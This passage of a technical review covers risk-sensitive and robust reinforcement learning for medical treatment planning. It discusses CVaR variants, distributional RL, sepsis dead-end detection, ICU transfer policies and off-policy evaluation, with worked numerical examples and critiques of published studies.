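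Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that adding a budget to the patient's state repairs it. The budget starts at the cut-off b in the CVaR formula, and the planner subtracts each reward as it arrives. With discounting, the planner also divides the remainder by γ. The goal is to minimise the expected shortfall at the end. In the example, b is 2 and the reward is 0 if the drug fails, so the budget is still 2. The expected shortfall is 2 without surgery and 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 with it, so surgery remains the right choice.

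Under this repair, a patient with the same chart who had already earned 2 points would have a budget of 0. Their expected shortfall would be 0.2 with surgery and 0 without, so the planner would advise against surgery. The awkward result is that two patients in the same condition get different advice because one had a better week beforehand.

In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the whole learning signal comes at the end of treatment. Muni and colleagues spread it out by rewarding each step according to how much it reduces the shortfall, and their algorithm finds policies for all risk levels in a single run. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) uses nearly the same construction for a wider class of risk measures.

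*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) takes another approach, tracking the risk level instead of a budget. In the example, α starts at 10% and rises to 100% once the drug has failed, because every such patient belongs to the worst 10%. Many later algorithms copied this method. However, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that it can miss the best policy, however fine the calculation. The method chooses treatments as if the later states that make up the worst cases were already known, so it can calculate a CVaR that no policy achieves. It still works for evaluating a fixed policy, and the budget method does not have this problem. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) adds that, under the risk-level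 approach, a single policy cannot always be optimal for every starting risk level.

Nested CVaR avoids time inconsistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) explains that, under standard conditions, a time-consistent measure must have this step-by-step form. In the example, nested CVaR rules out surgery from the start and never reverses that decision. However, it is often extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend their example by adding a complication that scores −5 and affects about 1 in 10,000 patients who start on the drug. Nested CVaR at 10% then favours an alternative to the drug that scores −4 for certain.

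The caution compounds with every step. Assuming the worst quarter of next states at each of 18 decisions over three days can restrict the calculation to one course of illness in 69 billion. Using one-hour steps over the same period would make it more cautious still, so the same α can represent different degrees of caution in studies with different time steps.

In *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Wang and Huang (2022) nevertheless recommend the nested version for clinical treatment planning, arguing that a catastrophe is unacceptable at any stage. That is reasonable for a treatment with one clearly defined disaster, such as a fatal overdose. It is much less reasonable in septic shock, where every option carries some risk of death and a planner that focuses on the worst case at each step may be unable to distinguish between them.

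### CVaR as protection against errors in the model

Chow and colleagues also proved that maximising static CVaR is equivalent to planning against an adversary who tampers with the model. The adversary may multiply each transition probability by a factor δ, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1 and the factors along any course of illness satisfy

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α

The average return under the most harmful tampering equals the CVaR. For treatment A at α = 25%, a budget of 4 lets the adversary raise the failure rate from 10% to 40%. The average return then falls to 6, which matches the CVaR calculated earlier.

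In the surgery example the budget is 10. If the adversary uses all of it to make the drug fail for everyone, it has none left to make surgery more dangerous, so the plan with surgery averages 0.7. Nested CVaR gives the adversary a new budget of 10 at every step, so the drug and the surgery both fail for everyone and the average is −2. This is a robust Markov decision process with rectangular sets. Chow and colleagues consider it very conservative for this reason, though they note that robust planning without rectangular sets is computationally intractable in general.

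Exponential utility has a similar interpretation. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, the adversary may shift the probabilities without a fixed limit but incurs a penalty that grows with their distance from the model's probabilities.

The form of the limit matters because some sets of models make the planner's task impossible. Chávez and Li prove that robust criteria are statistically intractable if they penalise extreme distortions too weakly. For example, if the adversary may move 5% of the probability to the worst possible outcome, however rare, the answer depends on an outcome that may never have appeared in the records.

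### Learning the whole distribution of returns

A planner with a dynamics model can estimate CVaR by simulating many rollouts and averaging the worst ones. *Distributional reinforcement learning* instead learns the distribution of returns for each state and treatment. Its modern form comes from Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), who set it out in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on Atari games. In place of the equation for the average return, it uses

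G(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γG(S′, A′)

where R is the reward and S′ and A′ are the next state and treatment, all of which may be random.

Many of these algorithms store the distribution as a list of evenly spaced quantiles. For treatment A, ten quantiles would be one 0 and nine 10s, which gives the correct average of 6 for the worst quarter. With only four quantiles, the lowest is the 12.5% point of the distribution. Because the treatment fails in only 10% of patients, all four would be 10, and the estimate would leave out the failures.

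A correct distribution of outcomes can still lead to the wrong policy. A common approach is to pick, at each step, the treatment with the best CVaR for the remaining course. Lim and Malik (2022) prove in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that this can produce a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR. In the surgery example, this approach rejects surgery and achieves a static CVaR of 0, when 0.7 was possible.

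The remedy is again to keep track of past rewards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) does this with a single method that covers CVaR, expected utilities and some kinds of constraint. The experiments used simple grid worlds and Pong, where a complete and accurate score is always available. A hospital would have to calculate a running score from the patient's chart, which has gaps.

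### Rare bad outcomes need more data

An average over the worst cases uses data from fewer patients than an average over everyone. With 100 recorded patients on treatment A, the standard error is 0.3 for the overall average and 1.2 for the average over the worst quarter. Estimating the worst-quarter average as precisely as the overall average would take 16 times as many recorded patients.

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves that the loss no algorithm can avoid during learning grows as 1/√α. In the hardest problems, halving α therefore at least doubles the number of patients needed for the same accuracy. For very large state spaces, *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) guarantees a given accuracy with a number of patients that quadruples when α halves. That number is an upper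 limit, and a better algorithm might need fewer.

For nested CVaR, Du and colleagues show that the difficulty of learning a good policy depends on how often patients reach the rarest states. A dangerous state that one patient in 10,000 reaches can determine a policy's value, so the algorithm has to learn about it despite having little data on it.

These three results apply to algorithms that can try treatments and observe the results. A planner limited to old records faces a harder problem, because doctors may have steered patients away from the dangerous states. Choosing a very small α makes the recommendation depend on the part of the model with the least data behind it, even though it may look like the safe option.

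### When the model itself is wrong

Chow and colleagues present CVaR as a single framework for chance and model error. The equivalence is exact, but it covers only model errors within the adversary's budget. For treatment A at α = 25%, that budget covers true failure rates up to four times the model's estimate. If the model estimates 10%, CVaR protects against a true rate of up to 40%. If the model estimates 2%, it protects only up to 8%, which is below the true rate of 10%.

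Risk-sensitive control gives no protection against outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability. Godbout and Durand point out that the adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Suppose the records contain 20 patients who received treatment A. There is a 12% chance that the treatment failed in none of them. In that case, a model based on counting would predict a score of 10 for everyone given A, and A would beat B at every risk level.

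The planner can combine CVaR with pessimism about the model. With no failures among 20 patients, the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate is about 14%. At that rate, the worst quarter of cases under A averages 4.4, so the planner chooses B. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that learns how a policy's average return varies between plausible models, separately from how returns vary by chance within one model.

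Even the combination fails for the 200 patients with identical records. The uncorrected model predicts 33% mortality with treatment and 18% without. If the return is survival, CVaR is higher without treatment when α is above 18%, and otherwise it is 0 for both options, so no level of risk aversion would lead the planner to recommend the treatment, even though it saves lives.

### Who should set the risk level

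The choice between A and B depends only on whether α is above or below 50%, and data cannot settle which it should be. Ávila Pires and colleagues leave it to "the designer", the person who builds the system, to state the objective. In medicine, an engineer would then decide how much average benefit a patient should give up to avoid a bad outcome.

People differ in how they make this trade-off. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 volunteers in a simple two-step game. A CVaR model described the choices of about 40% of them better than a model based on averages, and many of that group had an α below 20%. The stakes were very low, so the figures are weak evidence about decisions in intensive care, but they are a reason to doubt that one α suits everyone.

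A designer who uses the plain average still builds in an attitude to risk when choosing the scores, for example by deciding how much worse death is than disability. If a failure of treatment A scored −10 instead of 0, A's average would fall to 8, the same as B's.

The strongest argument for letting the patient choose α is that the patient lives with the result. But clinicians usually cannot ask a man in septic shock, and his family may find "the worst 25% of cases" hard to interpret. The phrase is also ambiguous, because for him it means the worst quarter of his own possible outcomes, while for a hospital it may mean the quarter of its patients who do worst, most of whom may have arrived sicker. A policy that is good for the hospital's worst quarter may be far too cautious or too bold for him.

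It is sensible for designers to limit α to the range the data can support and show where the recommendation changes, as it does at 50% for A and B. The patient or family can then choose with the doctor. This need not take much extra computation, because the algorithm of Muni and colleagues computes all risk levels together.

Static CVaR still fits badly with consent, because it assumes that everyone will stick to the original plan. Once the drug has failed in the surgery example, the planner maximises the average outcome for the remaining patients, with no extra protection against a bad operation. A patient who agreed to the plan on the first day may now see that risk differently, and has the right to refuse the operation.

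## Risk-sensitive control in medical research

Medical researchers have applied risk-sensitive methods to four problems: harms that are worse in one direction than the other, rare bad outcomes, states from which patients seem unable to recover, and transition probabilities that may be wrong. None of the ten studies described here on the last three problems tested its method on patients. Seven used past records or models built from them, and three used only simulated or invented patients.

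### Uneven harm: blood glucose

A planner can account for differences in how harmful outcomes are through the reward alone. For people with diabetes, very low blood glucose can quickly cause unconsciousness or death, while high glucose does much of its damage over years. Low glucose usually means 70 mg/dL or less and high glucose means 180 to about 600 mg/dL, so the dangerous lows occupy a much narrower range. A reward based on distance from a target near 112 mg/dL would treat 50 and 180 as about equally bad.

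Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, describes a risk function that corrects for this. For a glucose level G in mg/dL, it is:

f(G) = 1.509[(ln G)^1.084 − 5.381]

risk = 10 f(G)²

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Distance from 112.5 | f | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −72.5 | −1.91 | 36.4 |
| 50 | −62.5 | −1.50 | 22.5 |
| 70 | −42.5 | −0.88 | 7.8 |
| 112.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | +67.5 | 0.88 | 7.7 |
| 300 | +187.5 | 1.84 | 34.0 |

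A level of 50 therefore counts almost three times as much as one of 180. The function also penalises swings. A person who spends half the day at 50 and half at 180 has a nearly ideal average of 115 but an average risk of 15, while a steady 115 has a risk close to 0. A controller that minimises average risk will avoid such swings without CVaR or any other special criterion. Kovatchev reports that this kind of analysis is already used to design automated insulin systems.

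Researchers often calculate the low blood glucose index by averaging risk across all readings, counting those that aren't low as zero. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, the index predicts severe lows, with values up to 1.1 indicating minimal risk and values above 5 indicating high risk. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* points out that a high index can come from many mild lows or a few serious ones. For example, a patient with 5% of readings at 50 and another with 14.5% at 70 both have an index of about 1.1. A limit on the index could therefore allow some dangerous lows.

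The weights in the risk function also depend on a choice of scale. Kovatchev's coefficients assign equal risk to glucose levels of 20 and 600 mg/dL, and to levels of 70 and 180, as *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* also reports. *Use of flash glucose monitoring for post-bariatric hypoglycaemia diagnosis and management* recalculated the coefficients for a sensor that reads from 40 to 500 and a normal range of 70 to 140. This moves the zero-risk point to about 96 and raises the risk score for a level of 180 from 8 to about 20. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* gives an alternative, the Magni function, which assigns a score of about 50 to a level of 50 and about 3 to a level of 180.

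Such differences can change which policy looks best. Suppose one insulin policy keeps a patient's glucose at 120 for 95% of the time and at 50 for the other 5%, while another keeps it at 120 for 70% of the time and at 180 for the other 30%. Kovatchev's function gives the first policy a lower average risk than the second (1.3 against 2.4), but the Magni function gives the second a lower average risk than the first (1.6 against 3.5).

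### Rare bad outcomes: CVaR in simulated patients

In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) developed an algorithm that learns a policy with a good CVaR from relatively few trials. It estimates the distribution of returns for each state and treatment. To make the estimate more optimistic, it subtracts c/√n from the estimated probability that the return is at or below each level, where n is the number of times it has tried the treatment in that state and c is a constant. This moves probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one. The shift is largest for rarely tried treatments, which encourages the algorithm to try them.

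Treatment A from the earlier comparison of criteria scores 0 in 10% of cases and 10 in the rest. If c is 0.5, after 25 trials the algorithm subtracts 10 percentage points from the failure rate, which removes all the failures and gives a CVaR of 10 at the 25% level. After 2,500 trials, it subtracts only one point, and the CVaR is 6.4, close to the true value of 6. This optimism makes sense only where the algorithm can try treatments safely, as in a simulator.

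Keramati and colleagues tested their algorithm in two medical simulators, aiming to improve the worst 25% of outcomes. In the HIV simulator, the algorithm chose every 20 days whether to give one of two classes of drug, both, or neither, over 1,000 days. In an open-source version of the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator, it chose one of six insulin doses after each of five meals. The researchers adjusted the algorithm's settings on one virtual adult and tested it on three others. The table shows how often these three had severely high or low blood sugar during learning, with 95% intervals over ten runs.

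| Virtual patient | Random exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% ± 3.6 | 4.2% ± 2.3 |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.6 |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 1.7% ± 0.6 |

Both columns come from programs that maximised CVaR, so the table shows the benefit of better exploration but not whether maximising CVaR is better than maximising the average. Keramati and colleagues left out a program that maximised the average because it would have had a different objective. But a hospital deciding whether to use CVaR would need that comparison.

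Much of the risk in these tests was also artificial. The original HIV simulator had no randomness, so the policy with the best average also had the best CVaR until the researchers added random variation in how well the drugs worked. They also added dose errors and injection delays to the diabetes simulator. The diabetes reward treated a blood glucose level of 50 mg/dL as only 1.3 times as bad as 180 mg/dL, compared with 2.9 times under Kovatchev's function, so a policy could be cautious under one function and risky under the other.

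### Medical dead ends

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues looked for *medical dead-ends*, states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their method identifies treatments to avoid, because they reasoned that limited records may be enough for this but not for identifying the best treatment.

The method learns two value functions without discounting. The first, Q_D, uses a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. If the estimate is correct, −Q_D(s, a) is the probability of death when treatment a is given in state s and followed by the best possible care. In a dead end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment. The second function, Q_R, uses a reward of 1 for recovery and is used to check the first.

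Fatemi and colleagues also propose a *security condition*. If a treatment leads to death or a dead end with probability of at least λ, a policy may choose it with probability of at most 1 − λ. A treatment with an 80% chance of leading there could therefore be chosen at most 20% of the time. They prove that a policy meets the condition if

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

This condition provides weak protection. Suppose the best achievable survival is 90% after one treatment and 60% after another. A policy could choose the worse treatment 60% of the time and still meet the condition, although survival would fall to 72%. In a true dead end, the condition limits the probability of choosing each option, including no treatment, to zero, so no policy can meet it.

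Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. They used four-hour steps and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The system raises a red flag when, for the median treatment, the estimated risk of death is at least 25% and the estimated chance of recovery is at most 75%. They chose these thresholds to limit both false alarms and missed deaths. But a patient with a 25% risk of death is far from a dead end as the paper defines it.

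The test set contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. Forty-eight hours before the end of the record, the system had flagged 2.7% of those who died and 0.2% of the survivors. If these rates applied to the whole test set, the system would have flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived, so roughly two in five of the patients flagged as beyond help would have lived. Persistent flags were more informative. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

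In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) replaced each average return with a distribution of returns, raised flags based on the distribution's conditional value at risk (CVaR), and added the conservative Q-learning penalty. They used data from 6,188 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, 836 of whom died, divided into one-hour steps. The new system raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier on average than the system that used average returns.

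Earlier flags follow almost automatically from the change, because CVaR is never higher than the average. The system also flagged survivors earlier, by a similar margin. Killian and colleagues therefore compared the systems over all possible thresholds too, using the AUROC for predicting death:

| Version | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Distribution of returns | 0.774 | 0.791 |

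The full system is clearly better than the original, but the penalty alone provides most of the gain. When both versions include the penalty, learning the distribution adds only 0.02.

CVaR also probably adds nothing here that a lower threshold would not. The return depends only on whether the patient survives, so exact CVaR estimates would rank patients by their risk of death, except that the highest risks would tie. With α = 10%, a 5% risk of death gives a CVaR of −0.5, and every risk above 10% gives −1. The improvement probably comes from how the networks learn rather than from risk sensitivity.

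### Untreatable or untreated?

A flag based on past deaths may mark a patient whom no treatment could save, or one whom doctors had stopped trying to save. Fatemi and colleagues define death as the last entry in the record when death is imminent, which can be hours or days before the patient dies. Their definition includes cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. In the patient notes they examined, they cite a discussion of moving to "comfort measures only" as confirmation that dead ends exist, but such a move could equally be the reason the patient died.

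Suppose 100 equally ill patients have identical charts. Doctors and families have agreed not to escalate care for 60 of them, and all 60 die. The other 40 receive full treatment, and 20 survive. If the dataset omits these agreements, the records show 80% mortality, although mortality would be 50% if everyone received full treatment.

The treatment warnings have a related problem. In 151 patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag, doses of fluid and vasopressor rose sharply four to eight hours before the flag. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead ends. But doctors also raise doses because they see a patient getting worse. The researchers argue that the patients who died were not inherently different from the survivors, because both groups had similar severity scores and estimated values before the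 flag. That comparison cannot rule out differences missing from the chart, such as the mottled skin in the example of the 200 patients.

Patient records cannot prove that a state is a dead end, although a single survivor can disprove it. If all 20 recorded patients in a state died, the true chance of survival could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit), even under the treatments they received.

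Stronger evidence would come from excluding patients with limits on their care, then checking whether the same states are fatal in hospitals that treat more aggressively. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method on another hospital's data. They left the causal question to later work, and Killian and colleagues make no causal claims.

This matters because a warning can influence the decision to stop treatment. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers*, mention that alerts based on severity scores sometimes lead staff to stop life support. A false dead-end flag could then cause the predicted death, as in the ECMO example. Both dead-end papers warn against using the flags to deny patients treatment. The evidence supports treating a flag only as a sign of high risk that calls for a doctor's attention.

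### Diabetes drugs and conflicting risk models

Planning decades of treatment for a chronic disease depends on transition probabilities that can be wrong. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes for Medical Treatment Decisions*, Zhang, Steimle and Denton (2015) studied when to start each glucose-lowering drug in type 2 diabetes. Their model tracks a patient's health level and current drugs until death or a major complication, such as a heart attack, stroke or kidney failure. They estimated its parameters from the medical records and pharmacy claims of a very large group of patients.

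Zhang, Steimle and Denton keep robust planning from being overly cautious by adding an *uncertainty budget*, which limits how far the probabilities can move in total. Suppose the estimated chances of good, fair and poor glucose control next year are 60%, 30% and 10%, each could be off by 10 points, and the three states are worth 10, 6 and 0. The average value is 7.8. Without a budget, the worst case moves 10 points from good to poor, which lowers the value to 6.8. This counts as two full deviations because both probabilities change by 10 points. A budget of one deviation allows a move of only 5 points, which lowers the value to 7.3.

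The budget reportedly controls the trade-off between average and worst-case performance. Its size is a matter of judgement, as is the choice of α in CVaR. The ranges reflect only sampling error in the records, not bias from hidden confounders.

For some diseases, researchers have several published risk models that disagree. As early as 2007, Kurt, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Robust Treatment Decisions for Managing Cardiovascular Risk*, set out to design cholesterol guidelines for type 2 diabetes that would hold up under three such models. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, instead give each model a weight and look for the single policy with the best weighted average:

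maximise λ₁V₁(π) + λ₂V₂(π) + …

Here V₁(π) is the value of policy π under the first model, and λ₁ is that model's weight. Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so they also developed fast approximations. They illustrated the method on blood pressure and cholesterol treatment, using conflicting models of cardiovascular risk.

A third option is to minimise the largest *regret*, the loss compared with the best policy for whichever model turns out to be right. The three criteria can each lead to a different policy, as in this invented example, where the values are years of healthy life gained per 1,000 patients.

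| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Equal-weight average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat early | 100 | 40 | **70** | 40 | 15 |
| Treat at moderate risk | 88 | 48 | 68 | 48 | **12** |
| Treat late | 60 | 55 | 57.5 | **55** | 40 |

Planning for the worst case lowers the average by 12.5 years, while minimising regret lowers it by only 2. The worst-case policy is a poor choice here unless the second model is much more likely to be right. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) tested the regret criterion on a medical problem with 20 health levels, three treatments and seven days, but with randomly generated treatment effects, so the test is more about computation than medicine.

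### Early transfer to intensive care

Grand-Clément and colleagues examined when to move patients from an ordinary ward to intensive care before they deteriorate. They used data from 174,632 admissions to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. Every six hours, a score estimated each patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours. They divided the scores into 10 levels and compared policies of transferring everyone above a given level if beds were available.

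Small errors in the transition probabilities could have a large effect on simulated hospital mortality. When the researchers drew the probabilities at random 20 times from within the 95% confidence intervals, mortality changed by a relative 3.8% on average and 8.8% at most. When they instead chose the least favourable probabilities from an uncertainty set, mortality rose by 18% to 23% with the narrowest set and by 40% to 50% with two others. A standard sensitivity analysis with random changes would therefore have missed most of the possible increase in mortality.

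The paper defends these worst cases partly by saying that some lie within the confidence intervals and so are "as likely as the nominal parameters". That is wrong, because values at the edge of an interval fit the data less well than those at the centre, and errors in many parameters are unlikely to line up in the most harmful way. Some of the worst cases also included probabilities outside their intervals. One from the narrowest set had 5 of its 130 probabilities outside, and one from a wider set had 20.

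The type of uncertainty set also matters. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that much research on robust planning and its applications has used rectangular sets, which treat errors for different states and treatments as unrelated. In the hospital study, the worst case in such a set lowered the chance of recovery and raised the chance of death at every severity level at once. It also produced the odd result that transferring more of the sickest patients reduced the number of occupied intensive-care beds.

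Grand-Clément and colleagues prefer sets that link the errors across severity levels, because the same medical factors affect patients at every level. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) had found that linking errors this way led to less pessimistic policies in an invented drug-dosing problem.

In the model of a single patient, the ordinary plan transferred 10.2% of patients early and the robust plan transferred 27.1%. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the robust plan never transfers fewer patients than the ordinary one. This is because the model treats only what happens on the ward as uncertain, so the worst case lowers the value of staying there but not the value of a transfer. If the benefit of transfer were also uncertain, the robust plan could transfer fewer patients than the ordinary one.

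That benefit is probably the least reliable number in the model, which assumes that 47.6% of patients who collapse on the ward die, compared with 0.09% of those transferred early. Both figures are simple averages from the records, in which 9.5% of all patients who entered intensive care died. Patients transferred early may have been much healthier than those who collapsed, and the robust plan does not guard against this.

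Robust planning can lead to more transfers or fewer, depending on whether the planner is protecting individual patients or the supply of beds. Suppose a hospital wants to keep average intensive-care occupancy below 72%. Based on the ordinary estimates, it would choose the policy that transfers 27.1% of patients, but occupancy would reach 74.0% in the worst case. If it planned for the worst case, it would transfer only 10.2%, and occupancy would be at most 71.9%. Expected mortality would be higher, however, because more early transfers generally meant fewer deaths in the simulations.

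### Robustness to hidden confounders

*Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Saghafian, 2023) applies robust planning to unobserved confounding, which confidence intervals do not account for. It evaluates treatment plans over a "cloud" of causal models, each with different assumptions about the confounders. The case study covers transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic who developed diabetes after surgery.

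The result still depends on how the planner weighs the models. The 200 records in the discussion of delphic uncertainty fit both a model in which treatment lowers mortality and one in which it raises it, and planning for the worst case favours withholding treatment. Minimising regret also favours withholding, because treating wrongly could raise mortality by 15 percentage points, while withholding wrongly could raise it by only 7.5. A weighted average favours treatment only if the model in which it lowers mortality has a weight of more than two thirds, and that weight has to come from medical knowledge or a trial.

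## Testing a model and its policy without treating patients

A trial is the most direct way to find out whether a learned policy helps, but trials are slow and expose patients to untested advice. Researchers therefore start with old records. They reweight recorded patients, fit a value function, combine the two, or simulate the policy in a dynamics model. For the 200 patients with identical records, all four methods would still give a better estimate for withholding a life-saving treatment than for giving it. The methods also have weaknesses even when the records contain everything relevant.

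### Reweighting recorded patients

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose treatments the new policy would have been likely to choose. With πₑ for the new policy and π_b for the behaviour policy, the weight of patient i is a product over all decisions, and the policy's estimated value is a weighted sum of returns:

wᵢ = Π πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

V = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

Here n is the number of recorded patients and Gᵢ is the return of patient i. If the new policy always picks one particular treatment, a patient whose doctors chose a different treatment even once has a weight of zero.

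The main problem is that the estimate can vary widely from sample to sample. Suppose clinicians choose the policy's treatment 80% of the time at each of 18 decisions. A patient whose treatments match the policy at all 18 has a weight of 1/0.8¹⁸, or about 55.5. Of 20,000 patients, about 360 should match. If 380 happen to match and all of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 105%.

*Weighted importance sampling* rules out such results by dividing by the total weight:

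V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The estimate now stays within the range of recorded outcomes, but it is biased when few patients followed the policy. If only one did, and that patient survived, the estimated survival rate is 100%.

*Per-decision importance sampling* weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢ,₀:ₜ rᵢ,ₜ

A treatment on the third day therefore does not affect how much a reward on the first day counts. This formula helps when rewards arrive throughout the stay. If the only reward is for survival at the end, it gives the same result as ordinary importance sampling. Both of medDreamer's scores came from weighted versions of this formula.

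All three formulas require analysts to estimate the clinicians' probabilities. Suppose clinicians have an 80% chance of choosing the policy's treatment at every decision, but the fitted model estimates 75% for sicker patients. After 18 decisions, those patients' weights are (0.80/0.75)¹⁸ ≈ 3.2 times what they should be, and the policy looks worse than it is. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) therefore examines the calibration of the clinician model as well as the policies.

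### How many patients followed the policy

The number of useful patients falls quickly as the policy departs from past practice. The figures in the table are calculated for an assumed 20,000 patients, 18 decisions and 80% survival among patients whose treatment matches the policy.

| Agreement at each decision | Patients who match throughout | 95% margin of error for survival |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7,944 | ±0.9 points |
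| 90% | 3,002 | ±1.4 points |
| 80% | 360 | ±4.1 points |
| 70% | 33 | ±14 points |
| 50% | 0.08 | no estimate |

Researchers also have to set aside records for testing. If they set aside a fifth of the 20,000, only about 72 patients match at 80% agreement, and the margin grows to ±9 points. This method is therefore most precise for policies that hardly change treatment. Shorter steps mean more decisions, such as 72 over three days if they are hourly, so matches become even rarer unless agreement at each step rises.

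Weights usually differ between patients, so counting matches is not enough. The *effective sample size* corrects for this:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 100 patients match, and 99 have a weight of 1 while the other has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about 4, and that one patient carries half of the total weight. The effective sample size fell to 50 or less in Sun and Tang's comparison of time steps. Analysts often cap the largest weights. This makes the estimate steadier but biases it, because capping reduces the influence of patients who received treatments that the policy favours and clinicians rarely chose.

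A simple way to check an estimator is to score policies that have no clinical justification. Luo scores random treatment and fixed rules such as always giving the minimum or maximum dose. In an earlier position paper, published in 2024 and based on more than 17,000 evaluations of sepsis policies, Luo and co-authors found that random treatment sometimes outscored trained policies, depending on the reward and the estimator. When that happens, a high score is weak evidence that a learned policy is good.

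### Fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimation

*Fitted Q evaluation* learns the value of the new policy from single steps, so it does not need patients who followed the policy throughout. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses the standard form, which repeatedly looks for the function f that minimises the average of

[r + γQₖ(s′, π(s′)) − f(s, a)]²

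over the recorded transitions. The best f becomes Qₖ₊₁, and the fitting starts again. The policy's estimated value is the average of Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over patients' starting states.

The weak point is Qₖ(s′, π(s′)), the value of the treatment the new policy would choose next. If few similar patients received that treatment, this value is an extrapolation, and each round of fitting carries the error back to earlier decisions. There is also no effective sample size that the analyst could use to detect the problem.

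Frost and colleagues also ran their insulin policies in the UVA/Padova simulator, so they could compare fitted Q evaluation's estimates with the policies' simulated returns. The estimator greatly overstated returns on the averaged data. The researchers trained each policy 50 times and ran it for 30 episodes on every test patient, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the averaged data caused part of the error, and another estimator might have done no better with them.

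The results are in units of reward, which clinicians cannot easily interpret. To relate expected return to survival, the glucocorticoid study divided patients into 20 groups by expected return and calculated the survival rate in each. Using these rates to estimate survival under a new policy requires the same doubtful assumption as medDreamer's mortality estimate.

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from a value function and uses reweighted patients to correct it. For a single decision, the formula is:

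V = (1/n) Σ [V̂(sᵢ) + ρᵢ(rᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

V̂ is the predicted value of the new policy, Q̂ is the predicted value of the treatment the patient received, and ρ is the new policy's probability of choosing that treatment divided by the doctors' probability. Suppose the new policy always gives a certain drug, and the value function predicts 80% survival with it. Doctors gave the drug to 50 of 100 similar patients by coin toss, and 35 of those 50 (70%) survived. The ratio is 2 for each treated patient and 0 for each untreated patient, so the average correction is −10 percentage points and the estimate falls to the observed 70%.

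With enough data, the estimate is right if either the value function or the model of clinicians' choices is right, but it can be wrong if both are wrong. With several decisions, the correction works backwards from the last one, but it uses a patient's data only from before their doctors first departed from the policy. From that point on, the estimate relies on the value function alone. If doctors agree with the policy on half of decisions, the treatment of 97% of patients departs from it within five decisions, so the data correct little of what the value function predicts for the rest of the stay. The few patients whose treatment matches the policy for longer have very large weights, which may be one reason the two estimates for SepsisAgent's untrained language models sometimes moved in opposite directions.

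### Why a policy should not be graded in its own model

The fourth method is to run the policy in a dynamics model and average the simulated returns over m rollouts:

V = (1/m) Σⱼ Σₜ γᵗ r(ŝₜ, aₜ), with aₜ drawn from π(ŝₜ) and ŝₜ₊₁ from p̂(ŝₜ, aₜ)

Simulated patients always follow the policy being tested, so there is no shortage of treatment histories that match it. The main weakness of testing in simulation is error in the model p̂, which more rollouts do not reduce.

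It is circular to test a policy in the same model that was used to train it. In the earlier example of twelve rare drug combinations, the planner chose one with a predicted mortality of about 12% and a true mortality of 25%. If a million simulated patients receive that combination in the same model, about 12% will die. The planner chose the combination because the model underestimated its mortality, and the test reproduces that underestimate as apparent evidence for the policy.

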